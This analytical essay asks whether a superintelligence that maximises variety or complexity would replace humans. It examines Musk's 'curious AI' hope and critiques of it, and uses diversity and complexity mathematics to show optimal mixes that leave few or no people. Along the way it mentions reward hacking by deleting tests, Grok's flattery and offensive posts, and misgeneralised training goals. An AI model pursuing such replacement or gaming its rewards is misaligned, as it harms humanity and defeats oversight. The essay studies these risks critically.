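# Would a diversity-maximising AI replace humans with more varied engineered structures?

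## The hope that a curious AI would keep humans, and the objection to it

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. One idea about how humanity might survive it is that an AI that valued interesting things would keep humans, because they are among the most interesting things there are. The replacement argument is the objection that such an AI could make something even more interesting out of the matter, energy and land that humans use, and would therefore do so.

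Elon Musk expressed the best-known version of this hope in July 2023, when he presented his new AI company, xAI, in an audio discussion on Twitter. Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that Musk wanted an AI whose purpose was to understand the universe. He thought the safest kind would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". His examples of "not humanity" were the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, which he judged less interesting than humanity even when combined.

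Curiosity also let Musk avoid programming a morality into an AI. Somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI trained to be good might become the exact opposite. An AI that kept people around because they were interesting would need no moral code. He presented this only as "the best thing I can come up with".

### The hope from 2023 to 2026

*Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports Musk's remarks at the July 2025 launch of a new version of xAI's chatbot Grok. He predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity and added that, if not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. This expressed a feeling more than an argument. He returned to the argument itself in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity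 goes. He said he loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring because it's got a bunch of rocks".

Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk said they were more interesting than rocks. Patel then stated the replacement argument briefly, saying "we're not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into". Musk agreed that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, but then gave a better answer than the one about rocks. He said that the range of different minds matters as well as their number. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells. Those robots would all be identical, and the AI would have lost all the information that goes with humanity, including any chance of seeing how humanity might develop.

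Musk most recently repeated the argument on *The Builders*, an interview programme hosted by the biographer Walter Isaacson. Isaacson recorded the conversation on 6 August 2026 and released it on 20 October, according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) from the Chinese news service 快科技. In *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation published by the business site 虎嗅网, Musk argues that a curious AI would value a humanity spreading across several planets far more than a lifeless universe. He expects it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance without much wish to rule them. He also connects the argument to his belief that the world may be a simulation, since whoever runs simulations would presumably switch off the dull ones first.

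Six weeks later, on *God Coded*, a podcast from the magazine Tablet released on 1 December 2026, he endorsed a different goal, which he had heard years before at a conference on AI safety. The AI would maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole (虎嗅网 translated this conversation too). The change matters because humans are part of the new goal. An AI that scores futures by how interesting they are can raise the score by replacing humans with something else, but one that scores them by how free humans are cannot, unless it stretches the meaning of "human".

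For three years, Musk has kept comparing humanity with lifeless things: asteroids in 2023, rocks in February 2026 and a dead universe in October. The only alternative he has considered that an AI would actually build is identical robots, and their lack of variety makes them a weak rival to humanity.

### Lizard-people and better uses of matter

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days of the 2023 discussion, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes curiosity, but notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies rarely fare well. A powerful observer's interest in humans doesn't guarantee that it will treat them well. It might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or want half the population to suffer as a control group.

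Alexander then asks, "Are humans more interesting than sentient lizard-people?" He doesn't know, and he asks whether the AI will kill all the humans and replace them with lizard-people if they are not. The example is a joke, but it is well chosen because lizard-people are as alive as humans, could be just as complicated, and have never been seen. None of the reasons for preferring humans to asteroids therefore applies to preferring humans to lizard-people.

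In another, nastier case, he supposes that the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is the way their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few simple facts about taste receptors. An AI that values complexity might then grow a trillion human fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. It would be right that humans are interesting, but it would keep only the interesting part. Even if humans as they are score highly, that doesn't protect the low-scoring parts of a human life, which may include most of what people care about.

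Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They discuss the hope that a curious AI would keep humans on a page of the book's website titled *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*. They doubt that a superintelligence would value fascination. A chess program wins without anything like a human player's drive to win, and an AI could likewise learn about the world without anything like curiosity. Even if it did have a drive toward the interesting and humans did interest it, they write, there would still be "ways to use our matter and energy that are far more 'interesting'". It might well build other minds to study or talk to, and for almost any set of values it could have, the most fascinating minds to build would not be human ones.

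They call this inevitable, which is a stronger claim than anything they prove on that page, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce on the African savannah, not to score well on whatever measure a future AI happens to use. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans scored highest of all the things that could be made from the same atoms, unless the measure itself refers to humans, as "interesting to people" and "human freedom" do.

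Alexander and the two book authors object that Musk compares humans only with rock, which is about the easiest arrangement of matter to beat. Humans would have to beat every arrangement that the AI could build instead. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the general rule that anyone considering such goals has to "think about maximization, not only comparing to other trivial alternatives".

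### Maximisers and opportunity cost

A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever available future scores highest on one measure and gives weight to nothing else. Few people are like this. Someone who loves old maps will buy some, but will not sell the house to buy more. A maximiser never settles for a score that is good enough, and it doesn't favour what already exists. It will choose a future that scores 80.1 over one that scores 80, whatever it has to remove to get there.

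The opportunity cost of using something one way is the value of the best other use one gives up. A car park may earn good money, but if a block of flats on the same plot would earn ten times as much, the owner gives up a fortune by keeping the car park. In an invented example, the Earth scores 1 as bare rock, 100 with its people, and 130 when rebuilt to suit the measure. Musk's comparison holds here, since the Earth with people scores a hundred times as much as bare rock. But a maximiser chooses by comparing humans with the best alternative, and if it can reach 130, it gives up 30 points by leaving them where they are.

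If the figure were 90 instead of 130, humans would stay. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on the measure, and people who discuss the hope tend to conflate several. *Variety* is how many different kinds of thing a collection contains and how evenly it is divided among them. *Complexity* is how much it takes to describe or produce a thing. *Novelty* is how different a thing is from what someone has already seen or recorded. *Interestingness* is how much a thing offers a particular observer to learn or attend to, so it changes with the observer.

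A scrapbook is enough to pull them apart. It already holds pages of English prose and tables of figures, and there is room for one more page of 1,040 characters. Here are the candidates:

- the alphabet, written out forty times;
- 1,040 digits from rolls of a ten-sided die;
- one letter of the Georgian script, over and over;
- the next page of a detective story that the scrapbook's owner is halfway through.

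The alphabet page has the most variety. It has 26 equally common characters, while the dice page has ten and the Georgian page has one. The detective story's effective count is below 26 because it uses *e* much more often than *z*. But the alphabet page is also very simple, because a short rule generates all of it. The dice page is the most complex, measured by the shortest description, because its digits can't be described in a form much shorter than the digits themselves. It is a known oddity of this measure that random noise scores so high. The Georgian page is dull, but it is the most novel because it alone shares no character with anything already in the book. The owner would rather have the detective story, which would offer nothing to a reader who doesn't know English.

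So four maximisers with the same paper and ink would produce four different pages, and a person would want to read only one of them.

### The argument in five premises

In full, the replacement argument runs as follows.

1. The AI ranks possible futures by a measure of variety, complexity, interestingness or novelty, and by nothing else.
2. Some non-human arrangement of the resources that humans use scores higher on that measure than humans do.
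3. The AI can find such an arrangement and build it.
4. What humans add to the total score is worth less than what their resources could add otherwise.

   So the AI replaces humans.

5. That would be a loss.

Premises 2 and 4 look alike, but Musk's best reply depends on the difference between them. Here *S* is the score, *H* is humans and their habitats, *X* is the best thing the AI could build from the same resources, and *W* is everything else in the world. Under premise 2, X alone scores higher than H alone: S(X) > S(H). Under premise 4, adding X to a world that already contains a great deal gives a higher score than adding H: S(W + X) > S(W + H). The two premises would be equivalent if scores simply added up, but how much variety something adds depends on what is already there. For example, if a collection already holds 999 copies of a magnificent machine, another copy adds almost nothing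 to its variety, while a plain wooden spoon adds a new kind of object.

In his answer to Patel, Musk in effect denied premise 4. He argued that the galaxy will be full of robots anyway, that humans use a very small share of its resources, and that a few more identical robots are worth less than the only humans there are. This works if the robots are identical, but Mowshowitz asks why an AI that cares about difference would not make them different from each other. *X* stands for the best use of the resources, and there is no reason to think that the best use is another copy of something the AI already has. It also does not help much that the gain would be small, because a maximiser takes small gains too. Musk's reply does show that premise 4 does not follow from premise 2 alone. Someone who defends the argument has to show that *X* beats humans in a world that is already rich in other things.

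Musk grants most of premise 3, since his view leaves humans with no veto. He told Patel that he does not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that it would be foolish to assume they would if silicon intelligence came to exceed biological intelligence a million to one. Not everyone accepts premise 5. In the conversation that 虎嗅网 translated, Musk said he once told Google co-founder Larry Page that they had to make sure there would still be humans, not only machine consciousness, and that Page called him a speciesist.

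### Would any AI have such a goal?

Premise 1 is the most demanding of the five because it includes the words "and by nothing else". Musk has come closer than any other prominent developer to proposing such a goal, but even his proposals do not quite match it. At various times he has wanted the AI to be maximally curious, to understand the universe, to increase the "scope and scale" of consciousness and, most recently, to maximise human freedom. These goals could lead an AI to act in different ways. Mowshowitz points out that an AI that wanted only to understand the universe might prefer to make it easier to understand, and humanity's future is easiest to predict if humanity goes nowhere. An AI that wanted to watch interesting things would not have that motive. Musk also told Patel, half joking, that he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. If Grok followed that instruction,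 it would be giving weight to humans as such, and might keep them for that reason rather than because they are interesting.

Alexander thinks that even if a company settled on a goal of this kind, it could not put that goal into an AI. He lists this first of the two big problems he sees in Musk's plan. Developers shape an AI's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding some actions and penalising others. Many different goals would lead to the same rewarded actions, and the developers cannot tell which of them the AI has learned. In his example, a company rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training. If it learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system,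 it may clear the solar system out once it has the power, because it can be certain of everything about an empty one. If it learned to be curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate what it is studying.

xAI's own record since then gives this some support. In July 2025 Grok posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the episode in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. The company had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated, which is a fair attempt at asking for honesty. Musk then tried adjusting the instructions, without success, and complained that the trouble lay deeper, in the underlying model. He also described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated", which is close to the reverse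 of truth-seeking. One should not read too much into a chatbot's bad week. Instructions to a finished model are a much cruder tool than training, and offensive posts are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would want. Still, here was a company with every reason to want a truth-seeking AI, and what it had built was, by its owner's own description, a flatterer.

By February 2026 Musk was conceding the general point, telling Patel he wasn't saying that the AI would necessarily adhere to its mission, only that trying was better than not trying. Patel pressed him on reward hacking, where an AI earns its reward by a trick, such as deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Patel said developers could still catch this, but would find it harder as the systems grew more capable. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, since nobody can fool physics. Testing against reality may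 keep an AI's beliefs about rocket engines accurate, but it doesn't determine what the AI wants the engines for. Musk also said xAI was working on "debuggers" to trace where a model's thinking went wrong, but a company that still has to develop such tools cannot yet check which goal its training has produced.

The replacement argument is therefore conditional. It claims that an AI would replace humans if it ranked futures by their variety alone and the other premises held. It doesn't predict that anyone will build such an AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect disaster by other routes, think an AI is unlikely to value interestingness at all. If an AI valued variety alongside several other goals, what happened to humans would depend on whether any of those other goals led it to protect them.

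The doubts about training don't support Musk's hope, however, because it needs an AI that reliably cares about what is interesting, and cares enough to decide humanity's fate on that basis. If developers cannot install such a goal, the hope fails even without the lizard-people objection. If they can, premise 1 or something very close to it is true, and the remaining question is whether humans would be interesting enough for the AI to keep.

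## How diversity measures score humans against unfamiliar forms

Variety has the best-developed mathematics of the four goals. Ecologists have measured the diversity of forests and reefs since the middle of the twentieth century, though for a long time they couldn't agree how. In 1971, ecologist Stuart Hurlbert complained that his colleagues had defined species diversity in so many ways that it had become a "nonconcept". A consensus has since grown around one family of formulas, the Hill numbers, according to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025).

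The formulas come from ecology, but they work for any collection that can be sorted into types, as the mathematicians Leinster and Meckes note in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015). The formulas can therefore score people against whatever an AI might build from the same matter, which is the comparison in premise 2 of the replacement argument.

### From counting types to Hill numbers

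The simplest diversity measure is a count of the types present. An island's plant count, for example, rises whenever settlers introduce more species than they wipe out. But a count ignores how common each type is, so a single orchid adds as much as a million dandelions. There are eight species of great ape, as Leinster notes in *Entropy and diversity* (2020), but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so for many purposes there is effectively only one.

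Hill numbers, which take their name from the ecologist Mark Hill, allow for this by using each type's share of the collection. If pᵢ is the share of type i, and the shares add up to 1, the Hill number is

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The number q is the order, and it sets how much rare types matter. At order 0 every type counts equally and D is simply the number of types. As q rises, rare types matter less, until in the limit only the commonest type makes any difference. (At q = 1 the exponent divides by zero, so mathematicians use the value that D approaches as q gets close to 1.)

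At order 2, D is one divided by the chance that two random draws from the collection give the same type, if the first member is put back before the second draw. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, illustrate this with two imaginary forests of 1,000 trees. One has ten species with 100 trees each, so the chance of a match is one in ten and D is 10. The other has 900 trees of one species and 100 of another, so the chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and D is about 1.2.

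That 1.2 is an effective number of types, which means that the second forest is about as diverse as a hypothetical forest with 1.2 equally common, wholly different species. The alphabet page in the scrapbook, with its 26 equally common letters, has an effective number of 26 at every order.

The choice of order can change which of two collections counts as more diverse. Suppose one garden has four kinds of bird, one of them vastly more common than the rest, and another has three kinds in equal numbers. The first garden is more diverse at order 0 but less diverse at high orders. Leinster thinks neither answer is wrong, because some ecologists care most about rare species and others about balance.

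### Adding similarity

Hill numbers are seriously limited because they ignore how similar species are. A meadow with ten species of grass gets the same score as a meadow with ten very different plants if the proportions match. In 2012 Leinster and another mathematician, Christina Cobbold, addressed this by adding a similarity matrix, Z, which is a table of how alike each pair of types is, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

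With such a table one can work out how much a member of type i resembles a random member of the whole collection, on average:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Leinster calls this the *ordinariness* of type i. A type can be ordinary because it is common, but also because it resembles something common. In a landscape full of thorny bushes, he observes, any thorny bush will seem ordinary, even one from a rare species. The Leinster–Cobbold measure uses ordinariness where the Hill number uses a type's share:

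D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If different types have nothing in common, a type's ordinariness is its share of the collection, and the formula reduces to the Hill number. At order 2, D is one divided by the expected similarity of two randomly chosen members, so an expected similarity of 0.25 gives four effective types.

So nothing raises the score as much as adding a form unlike everything already present. Suppose an AI replaces a small, random slice of a collection with a newcomer. Most pairs of members don't include the newcomer, and they are as similar as before. The average similarity of the pairs that do include it equals the newcomer's ordinariness. The score therefore goes up if the newcomer is less ordinary than the average member, and it goes up most if its ordinariness is zero.

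For example, a world that contains only people, with each pair 0.99 similar, has an order-2 score of 1.010. If an AI replaces 1% of the people with other people, the score doesn't change. If it replaces them with a form that is 0.9 similar to people, the score rises to 1.012. If the form has nothing in common with people, the score rises to 1.031, a gain about eleven times as large.

This supports part of Musk's reply to Patel, since adding people would raise the score far more than adding another identical robot. Leinster and Meckes show that the most diverse mix of any two types is half of each, so a maximiser that could choose only between robots and people would turn about half of its robots into people. But an AI has more than two options, and by the same rule, adding Alexander's lizard-people would raise the score more than adding people if the lizard-people were less like the robots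 than people are.

### Eight billion people and a hundred engineered forms

The size of the human population raises its diversity score very little. If there are 8 billion people and any two of them have a similarity of 0.99, the chance of drawing the same person twice is negligible. The expected similarity of two random draws is therefore 0.99, and humanity counts as about 1.01 effective types.

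Now suppose the AI can build 100 engineered forms, in equal numbers, that have nothing in common. Two random draws match one time in a hundred, so the forms count as 100 types. That is about 99 times humanity's score, so premise 2 holds easily on these numbers.

But someone might object that every person is unique, and set the similarity between any two people to 0. Humanity then counts as 8 billion types and outscores the engineered forms by 80 million to one. The people and the engineered forms are the same as before, so the choice of similarity matrix decides the result.

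The two matrices are extremes. Between them, a large population in which every pair has similarity z scores about 1/z, however many members it has. To match the score of 100 completely dissimilar forms, people would need an average pairwise similarity of only 0.01. To match a million such forms, they would need an average of one millionth. Having 8 billion people instead of 8 million makes almost no difference to the score unless people have almost nothing in common.

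Leinster offers a way to judge such figures. Two equally common types with similarity z have a score of 2/(1 + z), so choosing a similarity amounts to deciding how many types a pair counts as. At a similarity of 0.99, two strangers count as 1.005 types, which seems too low. If they should count as 1.5 types, their similarity has to be one third, and the whole of humanity then scores 3. For humanity to tie with the 100 forms, two strangers would have to count as 1.98 types, close to the maximum of 2. That seems too high, since both strangers have a liver, a mother tongue and a fear of falling.

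Nor is it safe to rely on treating everyone as wholly distinct. If the small differences between people are enough to make each person a type of their own, small differences between engineered objects should be enough too. The AI could then beat humanity by making more than 8 billion objects, no two of them quite the same, and it could probably make them from much less matter than 8 billion human bodies contain. (The formula has no term for what each form costs to make, unlike the economist Martin Weitzman's approach to diversity, which compares costs with gains.)

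### The best mix

The AI could have a mix of people and engineered forms, rather than choosing between them as assumed so far. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a pond with one species of newt and two very similar species of frog. Equal thirds would not maximise diversity, because two-thirds of the pond would be frogs. If the frogs are 0.9 similar to each other and 0.4 similar to the newt, the most diverse pond is 47.8% newt and 26.1% each species of frog. Together, the two frog species get roughly the share that a single species quite different from the newt would have had.

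People would have to share in the same way, only there are 8 billion of them. Let *h* be the human share of the mix, and let *n* wholly dissimilar engineered forms divide the rest equally. Two random draws both give people with probability *h*², and those two people are 0.99 similar. The draws both give the same engineered form with probability (1 − *h*)²/*n*. Every other pair has nothing in common. The expected similarity is therefore

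0.99*h*² + (1 − *h*)²/*n*

and it is smallest, which makes the score highest, when *h* = 1/(1 + 0.99*n*). For 100 forms that is exactly 1%.

| Human share, with 100 engineered forms | Order-2 score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 55.6 |
| 1% | 101.0 |
| 0% | 100.0 |

A compromise in which people keep half of everything scores only 4 in the table, because a quarter of all random pairs would consist of two people. A world that is 1% human scores about one point more than a world with no humans, and one point is also what humanity scores by itself.

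If the total stays fixed at 8 billion individuals, 1% is 80 million people. With a million engineered forms, the human share that maximises diversity falls to about one in 990,000, or about 8,000 people. A maximiser using this measure would therefore keep humans as a type, but only in very small numbers. It would have no reason to keep any particular person, and for all but about 8,000 of the people alive at the start, the result is the same as removal.

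Choosing a different order doesn't help, even though a low q gives more importance to rare types. Leinster and Meckes prove that for any symmetric similarity matrix, some mix scores highest at every order at once, and that a mix which is best at any one order above 0 is best at all of them. *Scalably computing metric magnitude* (2026) describes the result, for well-behaved matrices, as "rendering q irrelevant". Ecologists who compare two existing forests can get different answers from different orders, but a maximiser that is free to choose the proportions can ignore the order, so the remaining choice is the similarity matrix.

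### When the best mix leaves humans out

The remnant survived because people had nothing in common with any of the engineered forms. But an AI might also build forms that resemble people. Suppose it makes A, which has a human body and a mind designed from scratch, and B, which has a human mind in a machine. People have a similarity of 0.8 to each of them, but A and B have a similarity of only 0.1 to each other.

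An even mix of A and B has an expected similarity of 0.55 and a diversity score of 1.82. A mix of equal thirds A, B and people has an expected similarity of 0.71 and a score of 1.41. Smaller human shares lower the score less, to 1.67 at 10% people and 1.80 at 1%, but any human share lowers it, so the score is highest with no people.

Ordinariness explains why. In a world of A and B, the average member has an ordinariness of 0.55, because half the population is its own type and the other half is almost nothing like it. A person there would have an ordinariness of 0.8, because A and B are both fairly similar to humans. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) defines a related quantity, the redundancy of one part of a community. This is the ratio of its members' ordinariness in the whole community to what their ordinariness would be if only their own part counted.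 In the equal-thirds world, redundancy is 2.6 for people and 1.9 for A or B, where 1 would mean that nothing elsewhere resembles them. People are therefore the most replaceable of the three, even though neither A nor B is identical to them.

Leinster and Meckes admit that it may shock ecologists that eliminating a species can raise diversity. They defend the idea with the example of a forest that contains one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. If an eleventh, equally common pine species arrives, pine dominates the forest even more, so it seems reasonable that diversity should fall. Removing that species would then make the forest more diverse. If any two pine species are 0.8 similar and none resembles the oak, adding the eleventh lowers the diversity score from 1.46 to 1.44.

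The forest makes the idea plausible, but it relies on equal numbers. Somebody who could set the proportions freely would keep all eleven pines, at 5% of the forest each, plant 45% oak, and score 2.22. Whether the best mix drops a type altogether depends on the matrix, and Leinster and Meckes give the exact condition. It uses a *weighting*, which is a list of numbers, one for each type, that satisfies Zw = 1 in every row. No species disappears from any best mix exactly when two things are true:

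- Z is positive definite, meaning that xᵀZx is greater than zero for every list of numbers x except all zeros;
- every number in the weighting is positive.

When both hold, dividing the weights by their total gives the one best mix. The matrix for people, A and B fails the test.

The example above eliminates people partly because its similarities don't come from a true distance. If they did, A and B couldn't be so unlike each other while both were so close to people. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so under the usual conversion from distance to similarity, Z = e^(−d), A and B would have to be at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 similar. Leinster's *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) proves that with three types or fewer, similarities of this kind never eliminate any type. The example works only if one judges different pairs on different grounds, as when people resemble A in their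 bodies and B in their minds. People do judge similarity like that, but an AI might not.

Adding a fourth type removes the difficulty. *Continuity of the magnitude for finite metric spaces with nonnegative weightings* (2026) includes an example in which a central type is two-thirds similar to each of three relatives, which are four-ninths similar to one another. These similarities do come from a true distance. The weighting gives each relative 3/5 and the central type −1/5. A collection can't contain a negative amount of a type, so the highest-scoring collection here leaves out the central type. Equal thirds of the three relatives score 1.59, while equal quarters of all four types score 1.50.

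If people are the central type, the remnant from the previous example is no longer safe. It was worth about one point to the AI, while three engineered relatives without the central type would be worth 1.59. People could easily become the central type, because an AI that knows a lot about humans and wants more variety might alter the human design in several directions. Each version would then resemble people more than it resembled the other versions.

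With some similarity matrices, maximising diversity eliminates no species. Leinster and Meckes show that this is true when similarity is based on a family tree, with species counted as more alike the more recently their ancestors split. It is also true when each type's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. An AI that measured diversity by ancestry would therefore keep some people, along with some of every other living thing. It's not obvious, however, where a family tree should put a mind copied from a human brain into a machine.

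Leinster and Meckes prove that finding the exact best mix is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient general method is known, although an ordinary laptop could solve cases with 25 types in a few seconds. This difficulty is only a weak objection to premise 3, because an AI doesn't need to know the best possible mix of everything to see that A and B score more without people than with them.

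### Proportions without amounts

All these scores depend only on relative abundance. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a forest burns down and the species were well mixed, its diversity does not change. Likewise, a disaster that killed half of all people and destroyed half of every other kind of thing would not change the score.

A diversity-maximising AI could reach the best human share without replacing anyone. With 100 engineered forms, that share is 1%. The AI could keep the total at 8 billion and replace 99% of humanity, or it could leave all 8 billion people alone and build 792 billion engineered objects somewhere else. Both worlds have the same score, and an AI that could use the rest of the solar system might find the second no harder to bring about.

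That works as long as the AI has only 100 designs. If it can keep inventing designs wholly unlike the rest, each new one can add another point, and one copy of each is enough because extra copies don't raise the score. Suppose there is room for 16 billion objects. If all 8 billion people stay and the other 8 billion objects are all different, the score is only about 4, because half of the collection is still nearly uniform. If the AI replaces everyone except one person, the score is 16 billion. That last person adds as much as one more engineered object would, so a maximiser would have no preference between them. Keeping a second person would lower the score by about two points.

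The AI could offset a large human population by making billions of copies of each engineered form, but the copies would take up space that it could use for new designs. The fact that the measure doesn't depend on amounts therefore protects people only while the AI is short of ideas and has plenty of space, because an AI with many ideas would always have a use for the space that people occupy.

### Who sets the similarities

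Whether people count as 1.01 types or 8 billion depends on similarity scores that a person or an AI has to choose. Leinster lists several ways to choose them, including comparing genes, ancestry or position in a taxonomy, or listing traits and taking the fraction on which two species match. The formula accepts all of these, and none is the correct one. If people are compared by species, they are all identical and humanity scores 1, but two strangers might have very little in common if they are compared by their memories.

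Leinster argues that ecologists can't avoid choosing a similarity matrix by going back to Hill numbers, because Hill numbers use one too, with the similarity between different species set to 0. He shows how much the choice matters with counts of six butterfly species from a rainforest in Ecuador. If every species is wholly distinct, the treetops have an order-2 score of 3.7 and the vegetation below them 3.2. If species from the same genus are 0.5 similar, the ranking reverses. The treetops drop to 2.4 and the lower vegetation only to 2.8, because most of the butterflies in the treetops belong to three species of one genus.

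Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice outside ecology when they measured how varied AI-generated pictures of Vienna were. They had to decide how similar the city's landmarks are, so they counted the links between them in Wikidata, an online database that volunteers edit. St Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche are three links apart, which gives them a similarity of 0.25. The State Opera is four links from either church, which gives a similarity of 0.2, so the cathedral counts as only slightly more like another church than like an opera house. These figures are a reasonable first attempt, but they partly reflect how Wikidata's editors arranged their categories, and a tidier database would have produced a different diversity score.

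In *Parametric and structure-aware information theory for multi-scale analysis of composition*, Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte (2026) divided England and Wales into regions by the jobs people do there. When they changed which occupations counted as related, the regions changed too.

In all these cases, the similarities depend on what somebody wants to know. Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, defines similarity as how interchangeable two things are "for the task at hand". Two bus drivers are nearly interchangeable to a passenger, but not to their children. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization*, states more generally that "diversity is always relative to a context". He is writing about language models whose output is too uniform, and he notes that people tend to disagree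 about which similarities and differences are meaningful. He concludes that anyone trying to increase diversity should spell out the context, including anything they want to conserve.

A superintelligence that maximises variety would get its context from its training, and there are reasons to expect its similarity matrix to be unfavourable to people. A shepherd can tell the sheep in a flock apart, while most visitors can't. People are very good at noticing how other people differ because so much of their lives depends on it, but an AI whose purposes had little to do with people would have less use for those distinctions. An AI that learned about similarity from human writing might inherit some of the human view. Even so, the similarity between two strangers would have to be as low as 0.01 before humanity could match even 100 wholly different forms.

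The AI's designers could instead write the matrix themselves, setting the similarity of any two people to 0 and that of any two machines to nearly 1. The maximiser would then fill the world with people, but those people would be safe because the designers had already decided that differences between people matter and differences between machines don't. Leinster and Meckes make the same point about animals and plants. People who feel that maximising diversity should never eliminate a species are assuming that the distinctions between species are valuable, they write, and anyone who wants to assume that "must build it into the model".

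## What complexity measures rank above a human being

Complexity seems to avoid the trouble with similarity matrices, because it is a property of a single object, not of a collection. An AI that valued complexity could score a person without deciding how much people resemble each other. It would need only a description of the person, such as a list of every atom and its position, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Computer scientists have several measures of how complex a string is. For each one, a simple way to test premise 2 is to ask what the AI could make from the 70 kilograms of matter in a person that would score higher than the person.

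### Kolmogorov complexity and warm water

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The string 010101…, continued to a million digits, scores very low because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. A million coin flips, recorded as 0s and 1s, almost certainly score about a million because, like the dice page in the scrapbook example, they have no pattern that a much shorter program could use. Most strings are like the coin flips, and fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

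The molecules of anything warm move at random, so their arrangement is unpredictable in the way a series of coin flips is. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) explain that the Kolmogorov complexity of a randomly produced string is close to the entropy of the process that produced it. Chemists have measured the entropy, or disorder, of most common substances. A full description of a person's molecules would take roughly 10²⁸ binary digits, of which the wiring of the brain accounts for perhaps a trillionth. Water has more entropy per kilogram than protein, fat or bone, so 70 kilograms of water at body temperature would have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a person of the same weight. The same weight of steam would have more than twice the complexity of the water.

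People who admire human complexity don't mean the random motion of molecules, so one could blur the object first and measure only the detail that remains. Aaronson and his co-authors call this *apparent complexity*. They simulated cream mixing into coffee on a grid, blurred each state, compressed the result, and used the file size as the score. When the particles interacted, the score was low while the cream was still on top, rose when the liquids were half mixed, and fell again once the cup was uniform. Bathwater and steam score almost nothing on this measure because blurring makes them uniform.

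But an AI can make its noise coarse enough to survive the blur. Suppose the blur removes everything smaller than a millimetre. The AI could then pour out 70 kilograms of plastic beads, each just over a millimetre wide, in a thousand shades of grey. Neighbouring bits of a liver look much alike at that scale, while the shade of one bead gives no clue to the shade of the next, so the heap would take far longer to describe than the person.

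### Logical depth and stored answers

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, the physicist Charles Bennett (2012) defends logical depth, a measure on which noise scores low however coarse it is. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A slightly longer program sometimes runs much faster, so Bennett's exact definition allows some slack. A string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the string, so the program's running time is the length of the string's most plausible history.

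Both 010101… and the coin flips are shallow, because their programs do little more than print. A deep string could come from a short program that generates a million logic puzzles, each so large that the best method needs a year to solve it, and writes 1 if a puzzle has a solution and 0 if it has none. The output, which might begin 11010, is only a million digits long, but the program takes a million years to run.

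People rank much higher on this measure. Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that a human body is more complex than a vat of nitroglycerine, although it has less free energy, the energy available to do work. The essay *Measuring Complexity* compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take a great many bits to describe, but another gas of the same kind is trivial to make, while evolution took several million years to select the condor's genes from among those of a vast number of failed birds. A person carries the results of a similar history and so ranks above the bathwater, the steam and the beads.

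The stored answers to a computation that took more steps than the history of life would still be deeper than any person. Bennett counts it as an advantage that depth has no maximum for an object of a given size. A small memory chip can hold the result of an arbitrarily long calculation, just as a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution.

An AI couldn't make such a chip quickly. Bennett proved a "slow growth law", under which a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones, so the AI would have to do the computing. This is an obstacle under premise 3, but it also gives the AI a use for people's atoms, because it could use as many processors and as much energy as it can get to produce the answers, even though storing them takes hardly any matter. It might not have to match four billion years of evolution step for step, because depth is measured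 by the fastest plausible route to an object, which may be much shorter than the one nature took.

Aaronson and colleagues object to running time as a measure of complexity because short, fast programs can produce patterns that most people would call complex, such as the tendrils of milk in a half-stirred coffee. The puzzle answers have the opposite problem, since they are extremely deep but anyone who didn't know the puzzles could easily mistake them for the results of coin flips.

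### Effective complexity

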